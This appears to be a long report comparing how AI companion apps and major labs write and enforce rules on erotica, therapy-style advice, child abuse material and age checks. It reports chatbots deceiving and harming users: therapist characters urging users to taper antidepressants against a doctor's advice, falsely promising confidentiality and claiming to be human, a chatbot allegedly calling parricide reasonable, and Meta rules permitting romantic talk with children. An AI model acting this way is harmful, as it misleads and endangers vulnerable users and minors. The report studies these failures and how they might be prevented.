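These rules depend on whether the violence is confined to the story, which can become unclear in a long role-play. Two Texas families allege in a lawsuit against Character.AI that a chatbot suggested to a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to Fortune. If the allegation is true, the rules would not allow the remark even if the conversation were called fiction, because the chatbot was commenting on the user's real parents.

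### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI has considered allowing erotica since at least 2024. After it published the first Model Spec that May, many users and developers supported what it called a "grown-up mode". OpenAI said it was exploring how to let people generate erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts", while keeping a ban on sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

In February 2025 OpenAI loosened its Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, describing the change as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the new wording, under which "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". The change was narrower than that wording suggests, because "prohibited" in the Model Spec meant banned in every context. Ordinary erotica moved into a category of sensitive content that the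 model could write only in special circumstances, and eight months later the model was still supposed to decline the explicit version of the train story.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a larger change in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health risks, but that new tools had mitigated those risks and the company could now relax the rules "in most cases". Verified adults would get erotica, and anyone whose age OpenAI could not confirm would get the teenage version.

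OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's adult content option in December 2025, but that month Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters to expect it in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI missed that date too. By September 2026, after repeated delays, the company no longer had a launch date but had not cancelled the project, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The article describes age checks as one of the main obstacles, since a system can mistake an adult for a minor and a teenager can try to fool it. It also mentions differing national laws, worries about emotional dependence, and OpenAI's decision to prioritize other improvements.

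The delay has left OpenAI's documents mismatched. Its current usage policies ban sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything sexual involving minors, but do not list consensual erotica for adults as a prohibited use. ChatGPT still refuses to write it. A user on OpenAI's community forum had already complained about this in a post titled "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No."

### xAI's companions and Meta's chatbot standards

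xAI released a sexualised companion without a comparable wait. Ani, one of the animated characters in the Grok app, is a young woman in a short black dress who flirts with the user. Journalists who tried the character found that it would hold sexual conversations, and that users could unlock a lingerie outfit by talking to it for long enough.

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people, but did not ban sexual content between adults and fictional characters. In August 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok's website had exposed the system prompts for several of its personas, including Ani and characters that acted as a doctor and a therapist. xAI's prompt for Ani described a jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user, a kind of dependence that other companies say they want to avoid.

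Meta's most troubling rules were internal. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation, cited by Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, whose headline said that Meta's "digital companions" would talk about sex with users, "even children". In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide which chatbot behaviour was acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

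The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child as attractive. It could, for example, tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also allowed images of adults, even elderly ones, being punched or kicked, but not images of gore or death. According to the standards, the examples did not necessarily represent "ideal or even preferable" behaviour.

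Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

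Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals that Reuters described. The example set a boundary at age 13, which suggests that somebody chose the limit deliberately rather than including the example by mistake. The standards do not show how often a chatbot spoke to a child in this way, but they are evidence that a company's public policy can be a poor guide to the instructions its reviewers follow. Outsiders can check those instructions only if the company publishes them or somebody leaks them.

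### Characters that pose as therapists or real people

Character.AI's guidelines tell users not to "seek to receive or provide" medical, legal, financial or tax advice, according to ConductAtlas. The rule covers the person asking as well as the character's creator, so someone who asks a "therapist" character about medication is arguably breaking it, even though the platform offers such characters.

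For *No license required* (2026), Ellen Hengesbach of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America tested five of the most-used generic "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. They had an open-ended conversation with each, posing as a user with mental health concerns who was taking an antidepressant and had doubts about it.

At first, the characters discouraged harmful steps such as stopping the medication abruptly. As the conversations went on, two of the five began supporting the user in tapering off the drug under the chatbot's supervision, and each provided a personalised plan. One of them encouraged the user to follow its instructions over the doctor's. Replies in the test also included "Forget the professional advice for a moment" and a suggestion that it was time to leave Prozac behind.

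All five characters told the user that the conversation was confidential, but Character.AI's terms say that it collects users' chats and may share their data with third parties. This finding is more clear-cut than the medical ones because it does not depend on any judgement about treatment. A therapist has a legal duty of confidentiality, but a character that promises confidentiality is making a false statement about the product.

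Five conversations can't show how often this happens, and two consumer groups that campaign for stricter rules chose the characters and the scenario. They did not run the same conversations on ChatGPT or Claude, so the test does not show that Character.AI is worse than either. But the characters were popular, and the advice got worse as the conversation got longer, which a company would miss if it checked only a character's first few replies.

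The law firm Baker Donelson describes an October 2025 revision of OpenAI's rule on professional advice that prohibited tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and reads it as an attempt to limit liability. The current wording applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. It also prohibits anyone from stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials. A person who asks ChatGPT about their own medication breaks neither rule, but a business that used OpenAI's model to run a "licensed psychiatrist" would break at least the rule on credentials. Google similarly prohibits misleading claims of expertise in health, finance or law when they are meant to deceive.

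The labs' rules about real people also focus on deception. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and Google forbids undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive. Neither rule necessarily forbids obvious parody.

Character.AI also bans impersonation, but its catalogue has included characters based on Justin Bieber and Rosa Parks, according to Hengesbach and Winters. Presumably the company does not count a character as impersonation if users know it is artificial. It has been more careful with minors. Harrison Dupré reported in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that the company appeared to have blocked under-18s from characters based on figures such as Elon Musk and Selena Gomez, and from popular fictional characters. At the time, it was facing two lawsuits over the welfare of minors.

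Anthropic lets business customers give Claude a different name and personality, but its constitution says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Hengesbach and Winters report that characters on Character.AI may say they are human when asked and may refer to a personal history. One therapist character told the test user, "I've lived pieces of this too".

### The argument over permissive rules

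OpenAI itself has made much of the case for permissive rules. In February 2025 it defined intellectual freedom as the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". The October 2026 Model Spec applies a similar idea to advice. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism. On this view, an adult who wants an erotic story has already made the relevant decision, and a refusal replaces the user's taste with the company's.

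Writers also complain that filters do not distinguish well between pornography and serious fiction that contains sex. The forum post about OpenAI's policy asks the company to "stop sterilizing art" and introduce an adult mode with age verification. Altman has said that some fiction should not be blocked for verified adults. Users want looser restrictions too. Wilkins describes users who spent months begging OpenAI to relax its rules, while Replika's users got erotic role-play back within weeks.

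There is even a case for tolerating therapist characters. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate that the United States has 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available provider. They also describe one study in which people reported benefits from using general chatbots for mental health support, and another in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of anxiety and depression. Only the first study supports leaving ordinary characters alone, and it relies on users' own accounts.

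Opponents of permissive rules focus on teenage users. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that teenagers could easily get explicit sexual role-play and dangerous advice on Character.AI, especially in voice mode. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use the platform. Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC cite a poll in which nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. The clinic wants companies to build limits on sexualised and emotionally manipulative conversations with minors into the product instead of relying on disclaimers. It also wants to ban the use of AI to impersonate licensed professionals.

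Both sides could accept erotica for adults if companies could reliably tell adults from minors, which is why OpenAI's project has depended heavily on age checks. But the clinic also wants European law to recognise psychological harm from dependency and manipulation at any age, and verifying that a user is an adult doesn't reduce that risk. Hengesbach and Winters add that flattery can increase a user's trust and keep them talking, so a company may come to see it as a feature.

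The argument from autonomy is much more convincing for an erotic story than for a companion. An adult who asks for a story gets what they asked for, and the exchange can end there. In a long relationship with a character like Ani, the adult's choices are responses to a persona that the company wrote to be jealous and needy. A rule that covers only explicit words would not change that persona.

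## How the rules are enforced: filters, testing and staff

A written rule protects users only if the company can detect a breach and act on it. Most of the differences between the companies show up in how they handle a user's request for sexual material involving a child. A company can have safeguards in the model's training data, at the input filter, in the model itself and at the output filter. It can then act against the account and report the user to the authorities.

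### Training data

A model that has never been trained on abuse material is less likely to produce it. But eSafety points out that a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography may still be able to generate abuse material.

Companies find known child abuse material by hash matching. Software calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, from each file and compares it with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material, keeps databases of these hashes. New material has no hash on record, so a classifier or a person has to find it.

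None of the four companion companies used hash matching on the training data for its proprietary models. This hardly matters for Chai and Nomi, which said they did not train on images. Character.AI ran classifiers over its text data, and for its other proprietary models it used datasets that it said others in the industry had cleaned. Chub AI had no proprietary models and Nomi did no pre-training, so both depended on whatever checks the models' original developers had made.

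OpenAI removes child sexual abuse material from its training data and reports confirmed cases to NCMEC, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). The document gives no figures for how much material the company has found.

### Checks on the prompt

The table shows what share of each companion company's models had a check for new CSEA material, self-harm or pornography between July and September 2025. It leaves out models that eSafety did not expect to have such a check, and it includes the checks that Chai's outside partner ran.

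| Company | Prompts: CSEA material | Prompts: self-harm | Prompts: pornography | Replies: CSEA material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chai | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Nomi | 67% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chub AI | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chai's lack of prompt checks on some models may be less serious than it looks. In its main findings, eSafety criticises the company only for missing checks on replies, which suggests that the models without prompt checks were text-to-speech models. Nomi's gap is more serious because its proprietary model was among those with no prompt check for self-harm or pornography.

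Chub AI's only check for new CSEA material in prompts was a blocklist of words and phrases. A blocklist doesn't account for meaning, so it can miss prohibited requests and flag innocent messages, such as a survivor's description of their abuse.

Uploaded images need separate checks. Character.AI used PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, on all its image models. Chub AI used a detector from the internet company Cloudflare and its own tool, but only on some models. Chai did not allow image uploads in chats. Nomi allowed them but did not check for known abuse images, explaining that users could not use an upload to replicate a likeness. That explanation addresses only what the model might generate, although the uploaded image may itself be illegal.

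OpenAI compares uploads with hashes of known child sexual abuse material from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. It uses Thorn's classifier to look for new material. OpenAI reports that its other classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that it uses blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for abuse material.

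Anthropic (2026) describes a similar combination of hash matching and classifiers, but only for its "first-party services", such as the Claude app. A companion company that builds on Claude therefore can't assume that Anthropic scans its users' uploads. OpenAI says it notifies developers when their users try to generate or upload abuse material, and bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent pattern of such attempts. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also advises developers to block related keywords and web addresses and to warn users who try to generate or upload this material.

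### The model and the reply

If the prompt gets through, the model can still refuse. Anthropic tests for this before releasing a model. Its system cards have separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. The tests cover single requests and longer conversations, and include harmless requests to check whether the model refuses too much.

Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without a system prompt to get a clearer view of the underlying model. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved a clear risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7%. Anthropic has since replaced both models, and a single request is an easier test than a long conversation with a companion. Even so, no companion company gave eSafety a comparable number.

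Character.AI filtered output by running classifiers on the replies of every relevant model, and showed users a warning when it filtered a reply. Chai used a reward model to score replies from the models it hosted itself. For the model its partner hosted, Chai argued that checking prompts was enough to block harmful replies "at the infrastructure level". This would be true only if every harmful reply followed a recognisably harmful prompt.

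Nomi checked replies for CSEA material on half its models. How many it checked for pornography is unclear, as with self-harm, because eSafety's text puts the share of models with no check at 33% and its description of the chart puts it at 67%. According to the text, Nomi's main proprietary model had no pornography check. Chub AI had no output filter, so the only further check on a request that got past its blocklist was the model's own tendency to refuse.

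OpenAI monitors for abuse and uses classifiers that use context. Human experts review a conversation only after a classifier flags it. This limits how many private chats its staff read, but it also makes reviewers unlikely to see anything the classifiers miss.

### Action against the account

Chub AI had the weakest filters but reported the toughest response to CSEA images in prompts. It said that when it detected such images, it removed them, reported them to an enforcement authority, told the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account.

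The other three were more lenient towards users who asked for new CSEA material. Nomi told users to stop and suspended them for seven days if they tried repeatedly, which eSafety called inappropriate for unlawful material. Chai had a separate model condemn the request and refuse to engage, and banned accounts after reports from other users. Character.AI did not ban or suspend users for prompts in which it detected new CSEA material, but did when the material appeared in the chatbot's reply, so the penalty for the same request could depend on whether the model complied.

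In September 2025 OpenAI said it reported and banned any user who tried to generate or upload child sexual abuse material. Its approach now seems more gradual. In November 2026 it announced warnings that interrupt attempts to find abuse material, explain the consequences and direct the user to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually account closure or a report to the authorities. It is unclear whether these steps replace the immediate ban or apply only to less serious attempts.

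A 24-hour pause is shorter than the suspension that eSafety criticised at Nomi. The argument for it is that a warning may persuade some people to seek help, whereas a banned user can move to a service with fewer checks. OpenAI developed the warnings with child-protection organisations, and two academics independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Nomi and Chai did not warn users that what they were looking for was criminal.

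Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so it could include very few people who asked for anything dangerous.

Anthropic reports that banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and that it overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it overturned 1,700 out of 52,000, about 3%. The higher rate could mean that its detection systems wrongly banned more users, or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

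### Reports to the authorities

US companies must by law report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline when they find it on their services. Character.AI, which confirmed 1,527 user reports of CSEA material in the three months, told eSafety that it reported known material in users' prompts but not new material. Chai confirmed eight user reports and Nomi two, but neither said that it reported anything to NCMEC or an enforcement authority. Whether US law required Chai and Nomi to report those cases depends on what the material was.

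The labs' numbers are much larger. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It sent 75,027 in the same months of 2025 and 947 in 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which summarises an Ars Technica article. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026.

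Google also publishes the total number of reports it makes to NCMEC, but not how many relate to AI, so its figures can't be compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company can file many reports even if its chatbot produces little abuse material. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, so they concerned images that existed before someone uploaded them. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. These three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The counts also include some duplication, since OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, as well as supplements to earlier reports.

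The totals depend heavily on how hard each company looks for abuse. A small group of companies files most of the world's reports, while thousands of registered providers file few or none, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free safety software. ROOST warns that the figures measure detection and reporting rather than the amount of abuse. A companion company with no reports may have no abuse on its service or no means of finding it. Hash matching would help little on an app where most activity is text.

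### OpenAI's detection tool

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier that smaller companies could use to find new abuse images. OpenAI announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, alongside the ChatGPT warnings. Approved organisations can use it for free. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier, which also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated.

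In OpenAI's own evaluation on images that users had uploaded, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool and found roughly the same number of abusive ones, so reviewers would have about half as many images to check. At fal, an early user that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service that was also an early user, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

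OpenAI also published a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a document that describes a model's design, tests and limits. According to ROOST, the card is the first for a classifier of this kind, and it reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

The card also explains why a classifier can look much more accurate in a test than in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, more than 99% of its flags are correct. On a service where 100 of every million uploads are abusive, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 innocent images, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A company that automatically banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent people.

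Because the material is so sensitive, OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free program, Coop, lets organisations do both, so cost is no longer a strong reason not to. But a person still has to look at the images, and two of the companion companies had nobody dedicated to that kind of work. The tool also does not address sexual conversations in text, which are the more common risk on a companion app.

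### How the companies test their safeguards

eSafety asked the companion companies for the error rate of every tool they used, and the answers were poor. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi said that it had once had them for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI said that its methods did not produce a single error rate, and that it instead measured how common harmful content was, how many of its classifiers' flags were correct and how much harmful content they caught. These are sensible measures, and arguably better than one error rate, but eSafety's report contains no results from them.

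All four companies said they used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Character.AI said it regularly tested every model in use. Chai said it tested each model before release and kept testing all of them afterwards. Nomi and Chub AI tested only some of their models.

The companies also responded differently to the results. Character.AI and Chai retrained their classifiers when testers found a weakness. Nomi held back models that failed its self-harm checks, and had thousands of beta testers test its proprietary model for self-harm and CSEA material. Chub AI made no changes as a result of red-teaming in those three months. None of the four used any of the AI safety frameworks eSafety listed, though Character.AI said its work was in line with their principles.

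US law limits how any company can test its safeguards against child sexual abuse material, because creating or possessing such material is a crime even for testing. OpenAI says the prohibition also covers simulated material, and has supported a New York bill that would give clear legal protection to companies doing responsible detection work. Until the law changes, even a well-funded lab has to test its protections against abuse images less directly than its other safeguards.

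### Staff

Companies that use automated filters still need trust and safety staff to check the filters' decisions, answer user reports and hear appeals. The table shows how many of these staff each companion company had on 30 September 2025.

| Company | Trust and safety staff | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), 5 engineers and 16 others |
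| Chai | 6.5 | Moderators, and engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety |
| Chub AI | 0 | Nobody dedicated to safety |
| Nomi | 0 | Seven employees in total, some of whom spent time on safety |

Character.AI's 37 people worked on a service with about 20 million monthly users, or one for every 540,000 users. The company confirmed 5,333 user reports about CSEA material, self-harm and pornography in three months, about 330 for each moderator. That workload seems manageable, but it leaves out reports the company rejected, everything its classifiers flagged and any harmful conversation that nobody reported. Users who enjoy a prohibited conversation, or are too young to recognise it as one, are unlikely to report it. All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed reports of CSEA material came from trusted flaggers, who are outside specialists in finding harmful content, rather than from ordinary users.

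The labs very probably employ more safety staff than Character.AI, but they publish too little about their staffing for a fair comparison. OpenAI mentions a child safety team, an investigations team and in-house experts, without saying how many people work in them. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, but its transparency page does not give the number of people who reviewed them. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) examined OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that none of their websites named a staff member, manager or board member accountable for responsible AI.

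### What system cards reveal and leave out

Character.AI's description of its Kaiju models, as summarised by Blockchain.News, mentioned phases of safety training and a built-in classifier. A reader can't tell from these facts how often the safeguards fail or whether each new model is safer than the last.

In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. It said it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A companion company that uses either model through Anthropic's API writes its own system prompt, so it does not automatically get the fix.

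The next month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on child safety and user wellbeing. It added that Opus 5's answers were sometimes too long and too detailed in conversations about reducing harm. A company that published only a list of safeguards would have no reason to mention such a fault.

Outsiders can also check the reporting, because the cards follow a similar format from one model to the next. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards were. It is a review of documents, so it does not establish that the models behave as the labs report.

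The models' cards, or technical documents, leave out a lot about how companies protect ordinary users. Aaronson and Moreno looked at the cards for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Google's cards covered evaluations of child safety and harmful content, and OpenAI's covered emotional dependency and the recognition of mental health symptoms. xAI's concentrated on preventing large-scale harm and contained little about individual users. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the companies explained well how its terms of use changed the way it trained its models.

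The labs also decide what counts as an acceptable result. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing Anthropic's November 2026 card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that scores on its tests for biological risks rise each time, but that it doesn't make clear what score would have triggered stricter rules. Anthropic's self-harm scores raise a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 98.6% means that about 14 in every 1,000 responses to clearly risky requests were not appropriate. A reader can judge that figure only by knowing how many such requests arrive and what the other safeguards catch.

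Some of the labs' disclosure is required by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for some features of claude.ai. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's automatic detection and its system for user reports. Because the requirement covers only those features, it does not give Europeans an account of the whole product like the one eSafety obtained from the companion companies.

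## Age checks and separate versions for minors

Many of the rules and filters described so far are stricter for users under 18, so they work only if the company knows which users are minors. Age assurance means verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. Companion companies and labs use the same four methods, often one after another.

### Four ways to check an age

The cheapest method is self-declaration, in which the company asks for a date of birth at sign-up and accepts the answer. The user gives up almost no privacy, but a 14-year-old can get past the check by entering an earlier year. Almost all the errors are minors recorded as adults, since few adults pretend to be children. eSafety has called relying on self-declaration alone "both flawed and inadequate".

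Age prediction infers a user's age from how they use the account. A model learns which patterns are more common among minors and scores each account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals may include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. A company can use the prediction to override a false date of birth, and the user doesn't have to do anything. But the model may mistake an adult for a minor, such as a parent or teacher who asks about algebra homework on a weekday afternoon.

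Age prediction reduces everyone's privacy, because the company has to analyse adults' behaviour to find the minors. Where verification is available, OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. Those users can therefore avoid the analysis by sending a selfie or an identity document to another company, but some will find that more intrusive.

Selfie estimation uses a model trained on the faces of people whose ages are known. The user takes a live photo, which makes it harder to use a picture of somebody else, and the model estimates an age. It can easily tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old, but a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may look the same. A company can set the pass mark higher, for example at an estimated age of 21, so that fewer 17-year-olds get through. Many 18-to-20-year-olds then fail and have to prove their age another way.

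An identity document is the most reliable proof of age because it records a date of birth. The checker reads the date and compares the photo on the document with a selfie, which stops most teenagers from using a parent's passport. Forgeries can still get through, and adults without a suitable document can't use the method. It also carries the greatest privacy risk, since it could connect a legal name to an account where somebody has discussed sex or suicidal thoughts.

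OpenAI reduces that risk by leaving the check to Persona, an identity verification company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the image. Users still have to trust Persona to delete the images, and some won't. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes an account from a user who was afraid of being hacked or identified and left a platform after it asked to verify their face.

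### What prediction errors do at scale

In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and its age predictor flags 90% of minors and 5% of adults. It flags 9 million minors and misses 1 million. It also flags 4.5 million of the 90 million adults. A third of the 13.5 million flagged accounts therefore belong to adults, even though the predictor is wrong about only one adult in twenty.

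The company can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score above which it treats an account as a minor's. The table compares the original setting with two others, which are also invented.

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 0.3 million | 13.5 million | 58% |
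| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| High | 75% | 1% | 2.5 million | 0.9 million | 11% |

The low threshold catches 700,000 more minors than the middle one but restricts another 9 million adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager can still use the assistant with some limits, while the same mistake on Character.AI removes open-ended chat, which is most of the product. Missing a minor matters more if the adult version offers erotica, as OpenAI's planned adult mode would.

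Companies have published very little about how often their age checks fail. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* provides the best figure, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of OpenAI's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users would get the adult version. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the adult mode in January 2026, partly because it expected minors to get around the protections.

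The 12% figure does not include adults misclassified as minors. During the global rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was tagging some adults as teenagers, and that users resented having to give up more privacy to correct it. Without the share of adults flagged, it is impossible to tell how many accounts in the teen version belong to adults, or whether OpenAI could catch more minors without wrongly flagging too many adults.

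### Companion companies before and after the eSafety notices

None of the four companies that eSafety questioned had robust age assurance between July and September 2025. They relied on self-declaration, the app stores' age ratings or both. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi permanently banned or suspended users they found to be underage. Chai took no action, so a child who gave their age could keep the account.

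In eSafety's survey of children aged 10 to 17, 5% had used a companion or an assistant intended for adults, and 2% had used an adults-only companion app. Two percent of Australia's 2.5 million children in that age group would be about 50,000.

Chai removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers judged them inappropriate for children, and both Chai and Chub AI let users switch explicit material on and off. These measures protect only children who don't look for such content. Chub AI also reported that it had blocked explicit companions for everyone in Australia from July 2025. But people there who searched for some of the companions got a message explaining that the law restricted the content and asking them to "use a VPN", software that hides a user's location and could therefore get around the block.

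The notices seem to have led to some changes. Character.AI told eSafety that it introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026, and Nomi said it had made or planned improvements to its own age assurance. By March 2026 Chai had ended free access in Australia, so users there have to pay to chat. Requiring a subscription keeps out some children, but a teenager with a bank card or gift card may easily get one.

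### How Character.AI came to exclude minors

In 2024, Character.AI launched a separate version for teenagers, with a model that had additional guardrails, a narrower set of characters, and classifiers adjusted to filter out more harmful material. Parents could get information about their child's use, and the app notified teenagers after they had spent an hour on it.

On 29 October 2025 Character.ai announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit until the deadline. BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reported that the company was facing several lawsuits from parents. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company explained its decision by referring to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".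 This was a significant concession, because the company had spent a year improving those controls for teenagers and its statement implied that better filters might not solve the problem.

Character.AI identified minors with an in-house model that estimates age from a user's interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). Users flagged as minors went to the existing teen version until it closed. According to TechBriefly (2025), the company also used outside services such as Persona, and moved on to facial recognition or a government document if these checks were not enough. This order limits how many people must provide a face scan or identity document, but a minor whom the first model misses may never reach the stronger checks.

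The ban covered only open-ended chat, the feature most people came for. Teenagers could still keep an account and make videos, stories and streams with characters. Feedbagel's *Character.AI launches structured Stories feature for teens, restricts open-ended chats* describes the main substitute for chat, Stories, as a structured adventure in which the user makes choices.

SiliconANGLE put the affected group at about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or 2 million people. If that figure came from the ages users declared, it would leave out every child who lied about their age. A user quoted by Futurism asked whether the developers realised that most of their users were probably under 18. Neither estimate is well supported. A predictor as good as the one in the middle row of the table would miss 200,000 minors if they made up 10% of the 20 million users, but a million if they made up half.

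Child safety advocates praised the announcement, but it also raised doubts about how the company would verify ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Some evidence supports these doubts. eSafety dates the end of under-18 chat in Australia to early 2026, after the announced deadline. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, says signing up with a false age is easy and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still got in. The study relies partly on their TikTok posts, so it can't show how many did.

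### What teenagers said about the ban

Some teenagers grieved when Character.AI banned users under 18. A 13-year-old quoted in WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* said, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots", and another teenager wrote about crying for days. A third used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

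Others were angry. In comments that Futurism collected, self-described minors blamed the developers, one another, and parents who had raised safety concerns. One wrote that the ban would never have happened if other teenagers had "just interacted with AI normally".

Anand, then the chief executive, said the ban "wasn't a very hard decision" after the company saw teenagers using bots for hours at a time or steering towards restricted topics, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. The company consulted teenagers through ConnectSafely, a nonprofit, on how to announce the ban without condescension, and gave users time to download their chats. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, thought teenagers' trouble logging off meant that "the tech worked exactly as designed", not that anything was wrong with them.

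In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing the chatbots could put some young people at risk of self-harm or suicide, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. This risk is a reason to withdraw access slowly and offer help, as Character.AI at least partly did. It is a weaker reason to keep the product open to new teenage users, who would form the same attachments.

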